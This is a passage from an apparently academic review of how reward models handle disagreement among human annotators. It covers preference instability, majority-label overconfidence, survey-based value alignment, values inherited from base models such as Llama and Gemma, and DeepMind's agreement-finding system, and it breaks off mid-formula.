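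Annotators may also fail to notice when a record of their choice is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. Poor memory probably explains part of this, because the answers were unfamiliar and people could no longer see both, but the result still suggests that many of the choices were not strongly held.

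Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which a developer would be unlikely to notice. Reversing 30% did far more damage when Wu picked the closest pairs than when he picked the clearest ones. Moral comparisons on which people hesitate are likely to be close pairs. When half of the labels were reversed, which left no information about anyone's preferences, the small model's scores tended to rise with the length of the answer. A reward model trained on uninformative choices may therefore still score some answers higher than others because of superficial features of the text.

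This complicates both readings of what reward models learn. Calling the result an "incoherent average" implies that annotators have standards to average, but some of what goes into the scores may be passing impressions. If those impressions are random, they pull scores towards a tie and make annotators look more divided than they are. Agreement in the data may not show a shared moral language either, since people may agree only because the wording led them to the same answer. People without settled views should be easier to persuade than the committed opponents Donagan described, which helps Stout's case for societies, but annotators who make one choice and move on have no chance to be persuaded.

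Some of the instability may even be a sign of agreement. An annotator who finds two answers equally acceptable may choose one on Monday and the other on Friday. Pairwise comparisons make her look inconsistent, but if she had judged each answer separately, as the Malaysian raters did, she could have accepted both on both days. Researchers could check this by giving the same people the same answers in both formats, some weeks apart. If people's choices changed mostly between answers they always accepted, much of the apparent noise in preference data would come from the comparison format.

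## Reward model scores on questions that split the annotators

If annotators split evenly between two answers, a reward model that fits their choices should give the answers about the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using reward models from 2024 and two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. The models mostly left as large a gap between the two scores when people were divided as when they agreed.

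### What the annotators disagreed about

In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and could call a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators preferred different answers, and left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

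The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. When the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, some annotators preferred a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

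Moral disagreement appears mostly in MultiPref, in disputes over refusals. For example, one prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, and the other listed some methods. This is close to a contested case, but such pairs are a small part of the data. The study is better evidence about how reward models handle disagreement in general than about how they handle moral disagreement.

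### Divided pairs scored like agreed ones

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained some on majority labels, as many developers do, and others on every annotator's label. Some models used the Bradley–Terry formula, and others used regression, which fits scores directly to the annotators' ratings from 1 to 5. They tested these models and two larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), on 500 new pairs.

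For the regression model trained on combined ratings, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. On divided pairs the gap was 1.22, rising to 1.34 when annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. So the model scored the two answers slightly closer together when annotators disagreed than when they agreed, but it did not treat strong disagreement as a tie.

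Training on every label made the Bradley–Terry model less confident about everything but did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer would win fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. Zhang and colleagues report that the score gaps on divided pairs still resembled those on agreed ones, probably because the network must predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people, and it can learn little about that from a handful of labels per pair.

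They also tested whether a small gap could warn a developer of disagreement. The detection score in the table below is the chance that a method ranks a random strongly divided pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer an annotator chose.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
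|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Skywork | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Distributional preference learning | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' bell curves | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' five-rating model | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

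Every single-score model did slightly worse than chance at detecting questions that split the annotators. Ties that annotators agreed on may explain part of this, since their score gaps are small too. The three models that predict a spread of scores did better. Zhang and colleagues' versions also learn from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred an answer, which probably explains why they beat distributional preference learning. Even the best model, with a detection score of 0.648, would get more than a third of such comparisons wrong.

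Developers now use language models alongside human annotators to judge answers, and these judges showed the same pattern. Given a standard prompt for judging chatbot answers, a language model picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. When annotators disagreed over whether the chatbot should have refused a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Replacing annotators with a language model therefore hides their disagreement and may also favour one side of it.

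### Majority labels and near ties

Majority labels make a reward model overconfident even when training works perfectly. Suppose 60% of a large population prefers the permissive answer on assisted dying. If the developer trains on individual choices, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is 0.41, which correctly predicts the 60% preference. If five people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the permissive answer wins 68% of the labels and the gap grows to 0.77. With 101 people per pair, it wins about 98% of the labels and the gap is nearly 4. Adding annotators therefore makes the scores more extreme when the developer keeps only majority labels.

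A model can be right to predict the majority's choice with high confidence even when many annotators disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of an item on which 40% of people disagree with the majority. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because that label is the majority's. The 100% is misleading only if someone reads it as the share of people who agree with the label.

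The level of a score also doesn't show whether a question splits annotators. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only within one prompt. If an answer about abortion and a recipe both score 1.2, that doesn't mean they are equally controversial.

Training on individual choices avoids the exaggeration but leaves a near tie ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how much ambiguity remains. They describe the annotators' views on a pair with three quantities. The first, μ, is the share who lean towards one answer minus the share who lean towards the other. The second, τ, measures lasting disagreement between people, and the third, α, is the share of responses that are really "neither" or "I can't say". When annotators have to pick an answer, and those with no preference pick at random, the chance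 that they choose the first answer is

P(first answer) = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so neither can be estimated from anonymous choices, however many are collected. For example, a 60 to 40 split, where μ is 0.2, could come from two camps with fixed views, or from a population in which 20% prefer the first answer and the other 80% have no preference and split evenly by chance.

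An even split has three extreme explanations, which the next table compares.

| Population | Two people disagree with each other | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would answer "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with fixed views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary comparisons provide only the first column. Asking some people the same question twice distinguishes the two camps from the other cases, and letting people answer "neither" distinguishes the indifferent population from the wavering one. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the first two columns always equals τ/2.

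The repeat test should work even if people are fairly inconsistent. In the kidney study, people departed from their own usual answer up to 20% of the time. If two equal camps were that inconsistent, a person would contradict themselves on 32% of repeated questions but disagree with a random other person on 50%. A modest survey could detect that gap. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make undecided people look certain. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

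A newer kind of reward model represents disagreement by giving each answer many scores instead of one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that turns random noise, step by step, into a score for a given answer. Repeating this many times produces a sample of scores, which can have several separate peaks. When the samples were compared with repeated human annotations, the scores formed more distinct peaks as people disagreed more, so the sample represents a dispute better than one number does. But the last stage of training still needs one number, and most of the experiments used the sample's average. If half the scores are near the top and half near the bottom, the average falls in the middle, where neither group of annotators would put the answer.

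### Who rates, and what happens to their disagreements

A developer can also change the data before training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point agreement scale. A language model without safety filtering wrote the answers, so many were objectionable. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, though this counts differences as small as "agree" against "strongly agree".

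Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. A political or ethnic group is therefore a poor stand-in for a moral tradition with its own standard.

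Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on the ratings without a separate reward model, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score their outputs for toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. These effects are small but consistent across the models. Some of them may come from how GPT-4o mini scores, because a group whose views happen to match its scoring will seem to produce better models. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' judgments also depend on their own standards.

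The treatment of disagreement had larger effects:

| Training labels | Fall in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But if raters differed on 85% of answers, requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 answers to learn from, so the poor result in the last row is hardly surprising. Comparing the average with the majority is fairer because both reduce each answer to one label. The average did 45% better, probably because it keeps some information from strong minority ratings.

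The same comparison weakens the case for calling this pluralism. Averaging blends the raters' standards into one number, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Success was also measured as lower toxicity according to one judge, so a model could do well without representing the minority's views at all.

Toxicity also fell more when the rating scale had more points, by 0.242 with five, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data as well.

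An older study of summaries helps explain why training only on agreed cases works badly. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, using sets with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a balanced range of agreement, and a random selection. The balanced set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. The high-agreement model's scores correlated much more strongly than the balanced model's with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35), but less strongly with their ratings of relevance (0.51 against 0.74).

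Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree when one summary is obviously worse, so a reward model learns only coarse distinctions from unanimous pairs. This suggests that a reward model trained on moral comparisons that annotators agree on would learn Stout's platitudes and little else. But disagreements about summaries are easier to resolve through discussion than disagreements about assisted dying. Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers behind the original data reached about 95% agreement after talking over their comparisons. Donagan's opponents on abortion would be unlikely to do the same.

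### The line between offensive and hateful

Disputes over hate speech come closer to moral disagreement. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers, not reward models, to label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Three crowd workers had labelled each of the 20,148 posts in the study, and they disagreed on nearly half. In 43% of the divided posts in the test set, all three workers saw something wrong but split between hateful and offensive.

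Carelessness doesn't seem to explain those splits. The workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58% of the cases where two of them chose different labels, at least half of the words that either had highlighted were highlighted by both. Some highlighted identical words and still disagreed, apparently because they set different thresholds for the same evidence.

The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels, one on the split of labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 workers, with those outputs averaged at the end. All three were right on 80% to 83% of the posts workers agreed on, but only 55% to 58% of the posts that divided them. They matched a minority worker's label on about 30% of the divided posts.

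Accuracy falls partly because the majority labels are unreliable. If a large population would divide 60 to 40 over whether a post is hateful, and three of its members split two to one, the two hold the population's majority view only 60% of the time. A classifier that always gave the population's preferred label would therefore score only 60% against the annotators' majority labels, barely more than the real classifiers did.

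The classifiers' confidence is more worrying. When the classifier trained on majority labels was wrong about a post on the line between hateful and offensive, it gave its wrong label an average probability of 71%. Training on the annotators' split lowered this to 65%. The classifier with separate outputs was less confident, at 50%, but it was the least accurate on divided posts. A classifier can represent a split because it gives each label its own probability, yet these classifiers were still too confident where people disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that reward models make the same mistake, but present this as a hypothesis to test.

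### Reward models on moral questions

Few studies have tested recent reward models on moral questions, and fewer have used questions that divide people. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined 27 models, five of them closely. One test described a situation and a person's intention, then offered two courses of action, one of which broke a common social norm that the prompt did not state. The five models gave the acceptable action the higher score 88% to 95% of the time, so they have learned many widely accepted moral rules.

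The models did worse on a set of ethics questions, with overall accuracy between 70% and 75%, and some of the failures came from the prompt format. On questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, the models scored close to chance until Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation. On everyday moral judgments, rewording the prompt raised one model's accuracy from 39% to 99.6%. A model's verdict can therefore depend on wording that has no moral importance. All these questions have a fixed right answer, so the results can't show what the models do in contested cases.

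Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found similar sensitivity to framing. They had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer (a word or part of a word) to value-laden prompts. Models trained for similar purposes gave substantially different scores, and common words tended to score too high. If annotators' choices contained a strong shared moral language and training reliably recovered it, we would expect the models to agree more. But developers don't train reward models to judge such short answers, so this is only weak evidence against a shared language.

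*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Nine participants each talked with a system for about 18 minutes and then labelled 50 cases. They agreed with one another only moderately. The system built a separate reward model for each person, which correctly predicted that person's labels 65% of the time, against 53% for a baseline. With only nine people, the true advantage could be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. Because each model predicted one person's labels, the study can't show what happens when a developer pools everyone's judgments.

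General-purpose reward models also handle individual differences badly outside morality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that leading models did poorly at choosing between answers of equal general quality when only one suited the user.

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' test with current reward models on moral dilemmas alone. Such a test would need a few hundred prompts, with perhaps a dozen annotators for each. All of them could answer "neither", and some would answer twice. Researchers have more often compared reward models with opinion surveys, which already record how large populations divide on many moral questions.

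## Opinion surveys and base models: whose values the scores follow

Opinion surveys record details that preference datasets usually leave out, such as how many people chose each answer and which groups they belong to. Yang found social stereotypes in seven open reward models and also compared the models' scores with survey results to see whose opinions the scores follow.

### Turning scores into opinions

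The main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans about subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. The data show how 60 groups answered, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. Yang gave each reward model a question, its list of options and one option as the answer, then did the same for the other options. A formula called softmax turned the scores into shares:

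share of option a = exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the options)

If three options score 2, 1 and 1, the model's "opinion" is 58% for the first and 21% for each of the others. With only two options, the calculation is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Yang then measured how closely a model's shares match those of a group of people:

alignment = average over all questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

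A perfect match gives an alignment of 1. When the options have a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", the distance depends on how many answers would have to move to make the model's shares match people's, and by how many steps. A model can have a high alignment even when its answers differ a lot from people's. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options from best to worst. A model with those shares reversed still has an alignment of 0.67, and a model that gives every option 25% has an alignment of 0.83.

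Yang's figures for all respondents pooled come from PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. Among the reward models, Pythia 7B had the best match, at 0.930, and Beaver the worst, at 0.732. PRISM's options have no natural order, so Yang used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two sets of shares lie from their average. On a question with two answers, a model that always gave 50% to each would have an alignment of 0.91 if people split 60 to 40, and 0.73 if they split 80 to 20. A model with no preference between the answers could therefore score close to the best or the worst result, depending on how evenly people split.

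### What the conversion assumes

The conversion uses a reward model's scores to estimate how people would divide among the options. This is accurate for two options under ideal conditions, because the Bradley–Terry formula was fitted to the share of people who preferred each one. It can be wrong for three or more options even when training works perfectly.

For example, when the hundred annotators ranked four answers about assisted dying, the reward model trained on their comparisons scored the neutral answer D about 0.69 above the three verdicts, A, B and C, which scored almost the same as each other. Softmax turns these scores into 40% for D and about 20% for each verdict. But if a pollster asked the annotators for their favourite answer, 34% would choose A, 33% B, 33% C and nobody D. The reward model's alignment with its own annotators would be about 0.51 by the Jensen–Shannon measure.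 A model that gave every answer 25% would align better, at 0.63.

The conversion also depends on the scale of the scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez point out that each reward model has its own scale, so they do not compare score gaps between models. In the one-token test by Christian and Kirk, the standard deviation of the scores was about 3.5 for one of the ten models and about 0.03 or less for another. If one option scores 3.5 above another, softmax gives it 97% of the share, but a lead of 0.03 gives it only 51%. So a model with a narrow scale will give the options nearly equal shares, even if it ranks them exactly as a model with a wide scale does. This may explain much of the difference between 0.930 and 0.732.

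Finally, annotators judge what a chatbot should say, while survey respondents give their own opinions. Someone who supports assisted dying may still want a chatbot to stay neutral, and a reward model that learned this preference from her would seem to match her opinion poorly. At least two of the seven models also learned partly from comparisons judged by AI, so the surveyed public isn't the group whose choices trained them.

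### The pooled public and the sixty groups

If reward models average people's opinions, they should match the pooled public better than they match any single group. Yang studied a different question and did not test this. Yang did report that the choice of reward model affected alignment much more than the choice of group did, so any advantage for the pooled public was probably small.

Even a clear advantage would be hard to interpret. Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, one splitting 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80, so the public as a whole splits 50 to 50. A model that answers 50 to 50 has a perfect alignment of 1 with the public but only 0.7 with each group. It might have learned both groups' views and averaged them, or it might have learned nothing about the question. With the distance Yang used for ordered options, any model's alignment with the pooled public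 is at least as high as its average alignment with the groups that make it up.

The seven models in Yang's study tended to rank the groups in the same order. People with incomes below $30,000, people in the South and people with less formal education were among the best matched, and people with very liberal or very conservative views were among the worst. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.30 for ethnic groups. The order was less consistent in PRISM, where the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the trait.

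Some of the lower figures are less informative than they look because they compare only two groups, so any two models either agree on the order or reverse it. The reported average of 0.05 for American citizens and non-citizens means that five of the seven models agree, and the 0.43 for men and women means that six do. With seven models, neither is far from what chance might produce.

The stable order could mean that reward models share a set of values closer to some groups than to others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, give a simpler explanation. They put survey questions to 43 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and shuffled the options to correct for a tendency to choose whichever was labelled "A". The answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question, so the models seemed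 to match whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. In the same series of Pew surveys that Yang used, these groups included low-income people and political moderates.

Yang's order fits this explanation well. Very liberal and very conservative people presumably give lopsided answers to political questions, so a model that gives the options nearly equal shares would match them badly whichever way its scores leaned. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested language models choosing between letters, and reward models scoring written answers might behave differently. One could easily check by adding an imaginary model that gives every option the same share and seeing whether it ranks the groups in the same order as the real models do.

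### Telling a model whose view to take

Yang also tried to move the models towards particular groups by adding a short text before each question. The text either gave a description such as "I was born as a female", told the model to answer as a member of the group, or stated the trait as a question and answer. None reliably improved the match with the target group, and most models did better without them. The measured effects were small, between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

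These prompts may have given the models little to work with, because it is hard to tell what a person thinks from a trait. The earlier study of American and German raters found that people in the same demographic group disagreed a good deal. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models a person's actual values. It used 18 value profiles built from the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 100 countries about topics such as religion, family and authority, and combined them with style preferences, such as short or long answers. The models then had to pick which of two answers the person would prefer.

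The study tested four language models acting as judges and two trained reward models. With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that a strong model had judged perfectly under that condition. So models can apply a stated standard, but they are much worse at finding the relevant part of a long description. When a person's values and style preferences pointed to different answers, all six models favoured style.

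Ghate and colleagues then removed the profiles to see which answers the models preferred by default. The models leaned towards secular answers and, more moderately, towards what the World Values Survey calls self-expression, which puts quality of life ahead of economic and physical security. All six models preferred answers in which God matters little and national pride is low. About 29% of the survey's 94,000 respondents were both secular and inclined to self-expression, while 41% were on the opposite side of both scales. Averaging the respondents' views would therefore not produce this lean.

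If the annotators were more secular than the world at large, averaging their views could produce the secular lean in the scores. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the lean reflects both the text that models learn from before preference training and the people or systems that label the comparisons. Separating these two sources requires training different base models on the same comparisons.

### Love and freedom

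The first hint came from Christian and Kirk's one-token test, which included the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer made two of the ten reward models, one from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from Meta's Llama 3.2. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to spellings of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top.

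Considered alone, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the differences in how the ten reward models ranked words. But reward models built on the same base also tended to have similar positions on a public leaderboard, and once the researchers took those positions into account, the base model explained little more.

The same study compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they ranked higher. The things ranged from "gravity" to "sliced bread". A reward model and the visitors put two randomly picked items in the same order about 65% of the time, while two reward models agreed about 78% of the time. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first.

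Reward models thus share some preferences that the visitors don't have. But the visitors were volunteers who saw pictures beside the items and had never judged chatbot answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the models' preferences differ from those of their own annotators.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the base model directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion covers relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). Ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the greatest or best thing and half for the worst.

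Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect a model's values. The differences were medium-sized and mostly in emphasis. Among the ten top-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both groups ranked "love" highly, but only the Llama-based models also ranked "freedom" highly.

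A second list, of 2,040 words, covered five moral themes. In prompts about the greatest thing, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. This evidence is weaker because the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way in prompts about the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words highly as both the best and the worst thing may just be scoring those words as more fitting one-word answers.

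### The same comparisons with different base models

The ten public models differed in size, developer and training data as well as in base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, the same settings and the usual Bradley–Terry formula. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps to see how its ranking of words changed.

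The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". About a third of the way through about 77,000 comparisons, which the models saw twice, the rankings settled and the gap stopped shrinking. The researchers repeated the training with different amounts of data from a second source and found that the amount mattered much more than the source. They concluded that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma.

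| Base models | Comparisons used in training | Gap between the models at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | About 77,000 | Narrower, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen, against Llama or Gemma | About 106,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, another team's method | More than 630,000 | Still large |

Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Qwen-based model and the others did not narrow and may have widened.

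The two models in the last row came from the developer whose models had put "love" and "freedom" first. That developer's method keeps the reward model close to the language model it started from, so that the reward model can still generate text. This may well be why the gap remained despite so much data, though Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also found the same difference in the base models. Before any preference training, Gemma was more likely than Llama to answer the "greatest thing" prompts with communion words, and Llama was more likely to answer with agency words. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only on bulk text.

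To find the largest differences between the base models, the researchers ran the last step of training backwards. Because that step ideally multiplies an answer's probability by exp(β × score), the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a word is, up to a constant, the score that would turn the first model into the second. Very rare words can produce huge ratios that have no practical effect, so the researchers weighted each word by how often the models would actually say it. With p and q for a word's probability in the two models, its weighted score is

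½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The researchers first checked the method by training a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the method recovered all ten. When they then applied it to the change from Gemma to Llama, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model. "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring of more than 85,000 tokens. The gap between the two words tended to grow with size, in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

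### How an inherited value survives training

Besides a shared standard and a blend of rival ones, these experiments support a third explanation of what a reward model values, which is the influence of its base model. The models in the controlled experiment learned from identical comparisons and still ranked words differently, so the difference must have come from their base models rather than the annotators' choices.

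Under the ideal conditions of the Borda theorem, the starting point should not matter, because the best-fitting scores depend only on the choices. The narrowing of the gap fits this. But real training stops long before it reaches those scores, and the comparisons give little information about most of the answers a model will later score. The model can score love or freedom high or low even if none of the comparisons mentions them.

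An inherited preference should be hardest to remove on contested questions. Suppose the base model leaves the permissive answer on assisted dying scored 0.2 higher than the restrictive one, so the reward model predicts that 55% of annotators will prefer it. The strength of the correction in training is the difference between the predicted share and the real one. If every annotator preferred the restrictive answer, that difference would be 0.55, and training would soon reverse the lean. If the annotators split evenly, it is only 0.05 and shrinks further as the scores approach a tie, so training may end with some of the lean in place.

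Later training can magnify the lean that remains in the reward model's scores, as it does any small gap in them. The language model may also start with the same lean, since developers may build both models from the same base. Christian and colleagues point out that, in that case, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves its values, while the reward model's scores reinforce them.

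Values inherited from the base model could also be mistaken for a shared moral language. A base model learns from the writing of millions of people and may pick up a fairly consistent outlook. That outlook could let a reward model built on the base model pass the tests of coherence and extension on assisted dying, even if the annotators' comparisons were deeply divided. Only the test of acceptance by the rival camps would still depend on the annotators.

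There is some evidence of the same thing in language models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked models what a person should say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how they weighed honesty against kindness. They trained all eight combinations of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more in the end than the dataset or the method. But half of the runs used the same reward model for both datasets, which probably made the datasets look less important than they are.

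Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) report in *Value Drifts* that different methods of preference training led to different values even when the preference data were the same. So the resulting values may depend on the base model and the training method as well as on the annotators' choices.

Stereotypes in reward models may be another case. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models tend to prefer sentences that go against racial and religious stereotypes, but also sentences that fit stereotypes about gender and occupation. Among 24 models, those with better benchmark scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more and, if anything, to favour gender stereotypes more. Preference data may contain many objections to racism and religious prejudice but fewer to the milder assumption that a nurse is a woman, which would leave the base model's associations between gender and occupation in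 place. As with the stereotypes Yang found, though, the annotators may have shared the assumption.

The experiments with words involve little moral dispute. Nearly everyone values both love and freedom, so few people would object to a model that ranks one word above the other. Reward models can also give very short answers strange scores. When Christian and Kirk asked for the single greatest thing, person or concept, one model's top choice was "Sports bra" and another's was the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". They found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several words, but those answers were often ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write.

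The controlled training used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters. The difference between Llama and Gemma also appears in much larger models, and the preferences of larger base models diverge more. But a larger reward model might learn more from the same comparisons, and Christian and colleagues did not measure how inheritance changes with size during reward training.

The closest evidence on contested cases comes from the six models that Ghate and colleagues tested without profiles. They agreed about God and national pride, and diverged most on abortion, homosexuality and whether other people can be trusted. Base models with different leanings could produce this pattern if the comparisons barely favored either side on abortion and homosexuality. But the models also differed in their preference data, and in some pairs about abortion the less fitting answer was only more neutral, so a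 model may have been choosing between a stance and no stance rather than between opposing stances. Training reward models from Llama, Gemma and Qwen on the same comparisons about abortion or assisted dying would show how much the verdicts depend on the base model. Agreement between them would be harder to interpret, because the three base models were probably trained on much of the same text.

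## Models built to find agreement or to keep standards apart

Some researchers no longer use one score to represent everybody. Some of their systems write new statements and look for one that people with opposing views will accept. Others keep several sets of scores so that rival standards stay separate.

### DeepMind's search for agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe a system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built from a language model with 70 billion parameters. The questions mostly concerned British public policy, such as whether to lower speed limits or raise taxes on the rich. The researchers removed any question that seemed likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers. A round went as follows:

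1. Four or five people each wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion. They had already rated a plain statement of the proposal, which showed how divided the group was.
2. The language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, given that person's own opinion.
4. A welfare rule combined the predictions for each candidate into one number, and the system kept the candidate with the highest.
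5. The group rated the chosen statement for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

The reward model learned from pairwise comparisons in the usual way, but it also took the annotator's opinion on the question as input. This supplies some of the hidden context, so the model can score the same answer high for one person and low for another.

The welfare rule belongs to a family with one adjustable number, α. With u for a person's predicted agreement, it reads:

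W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

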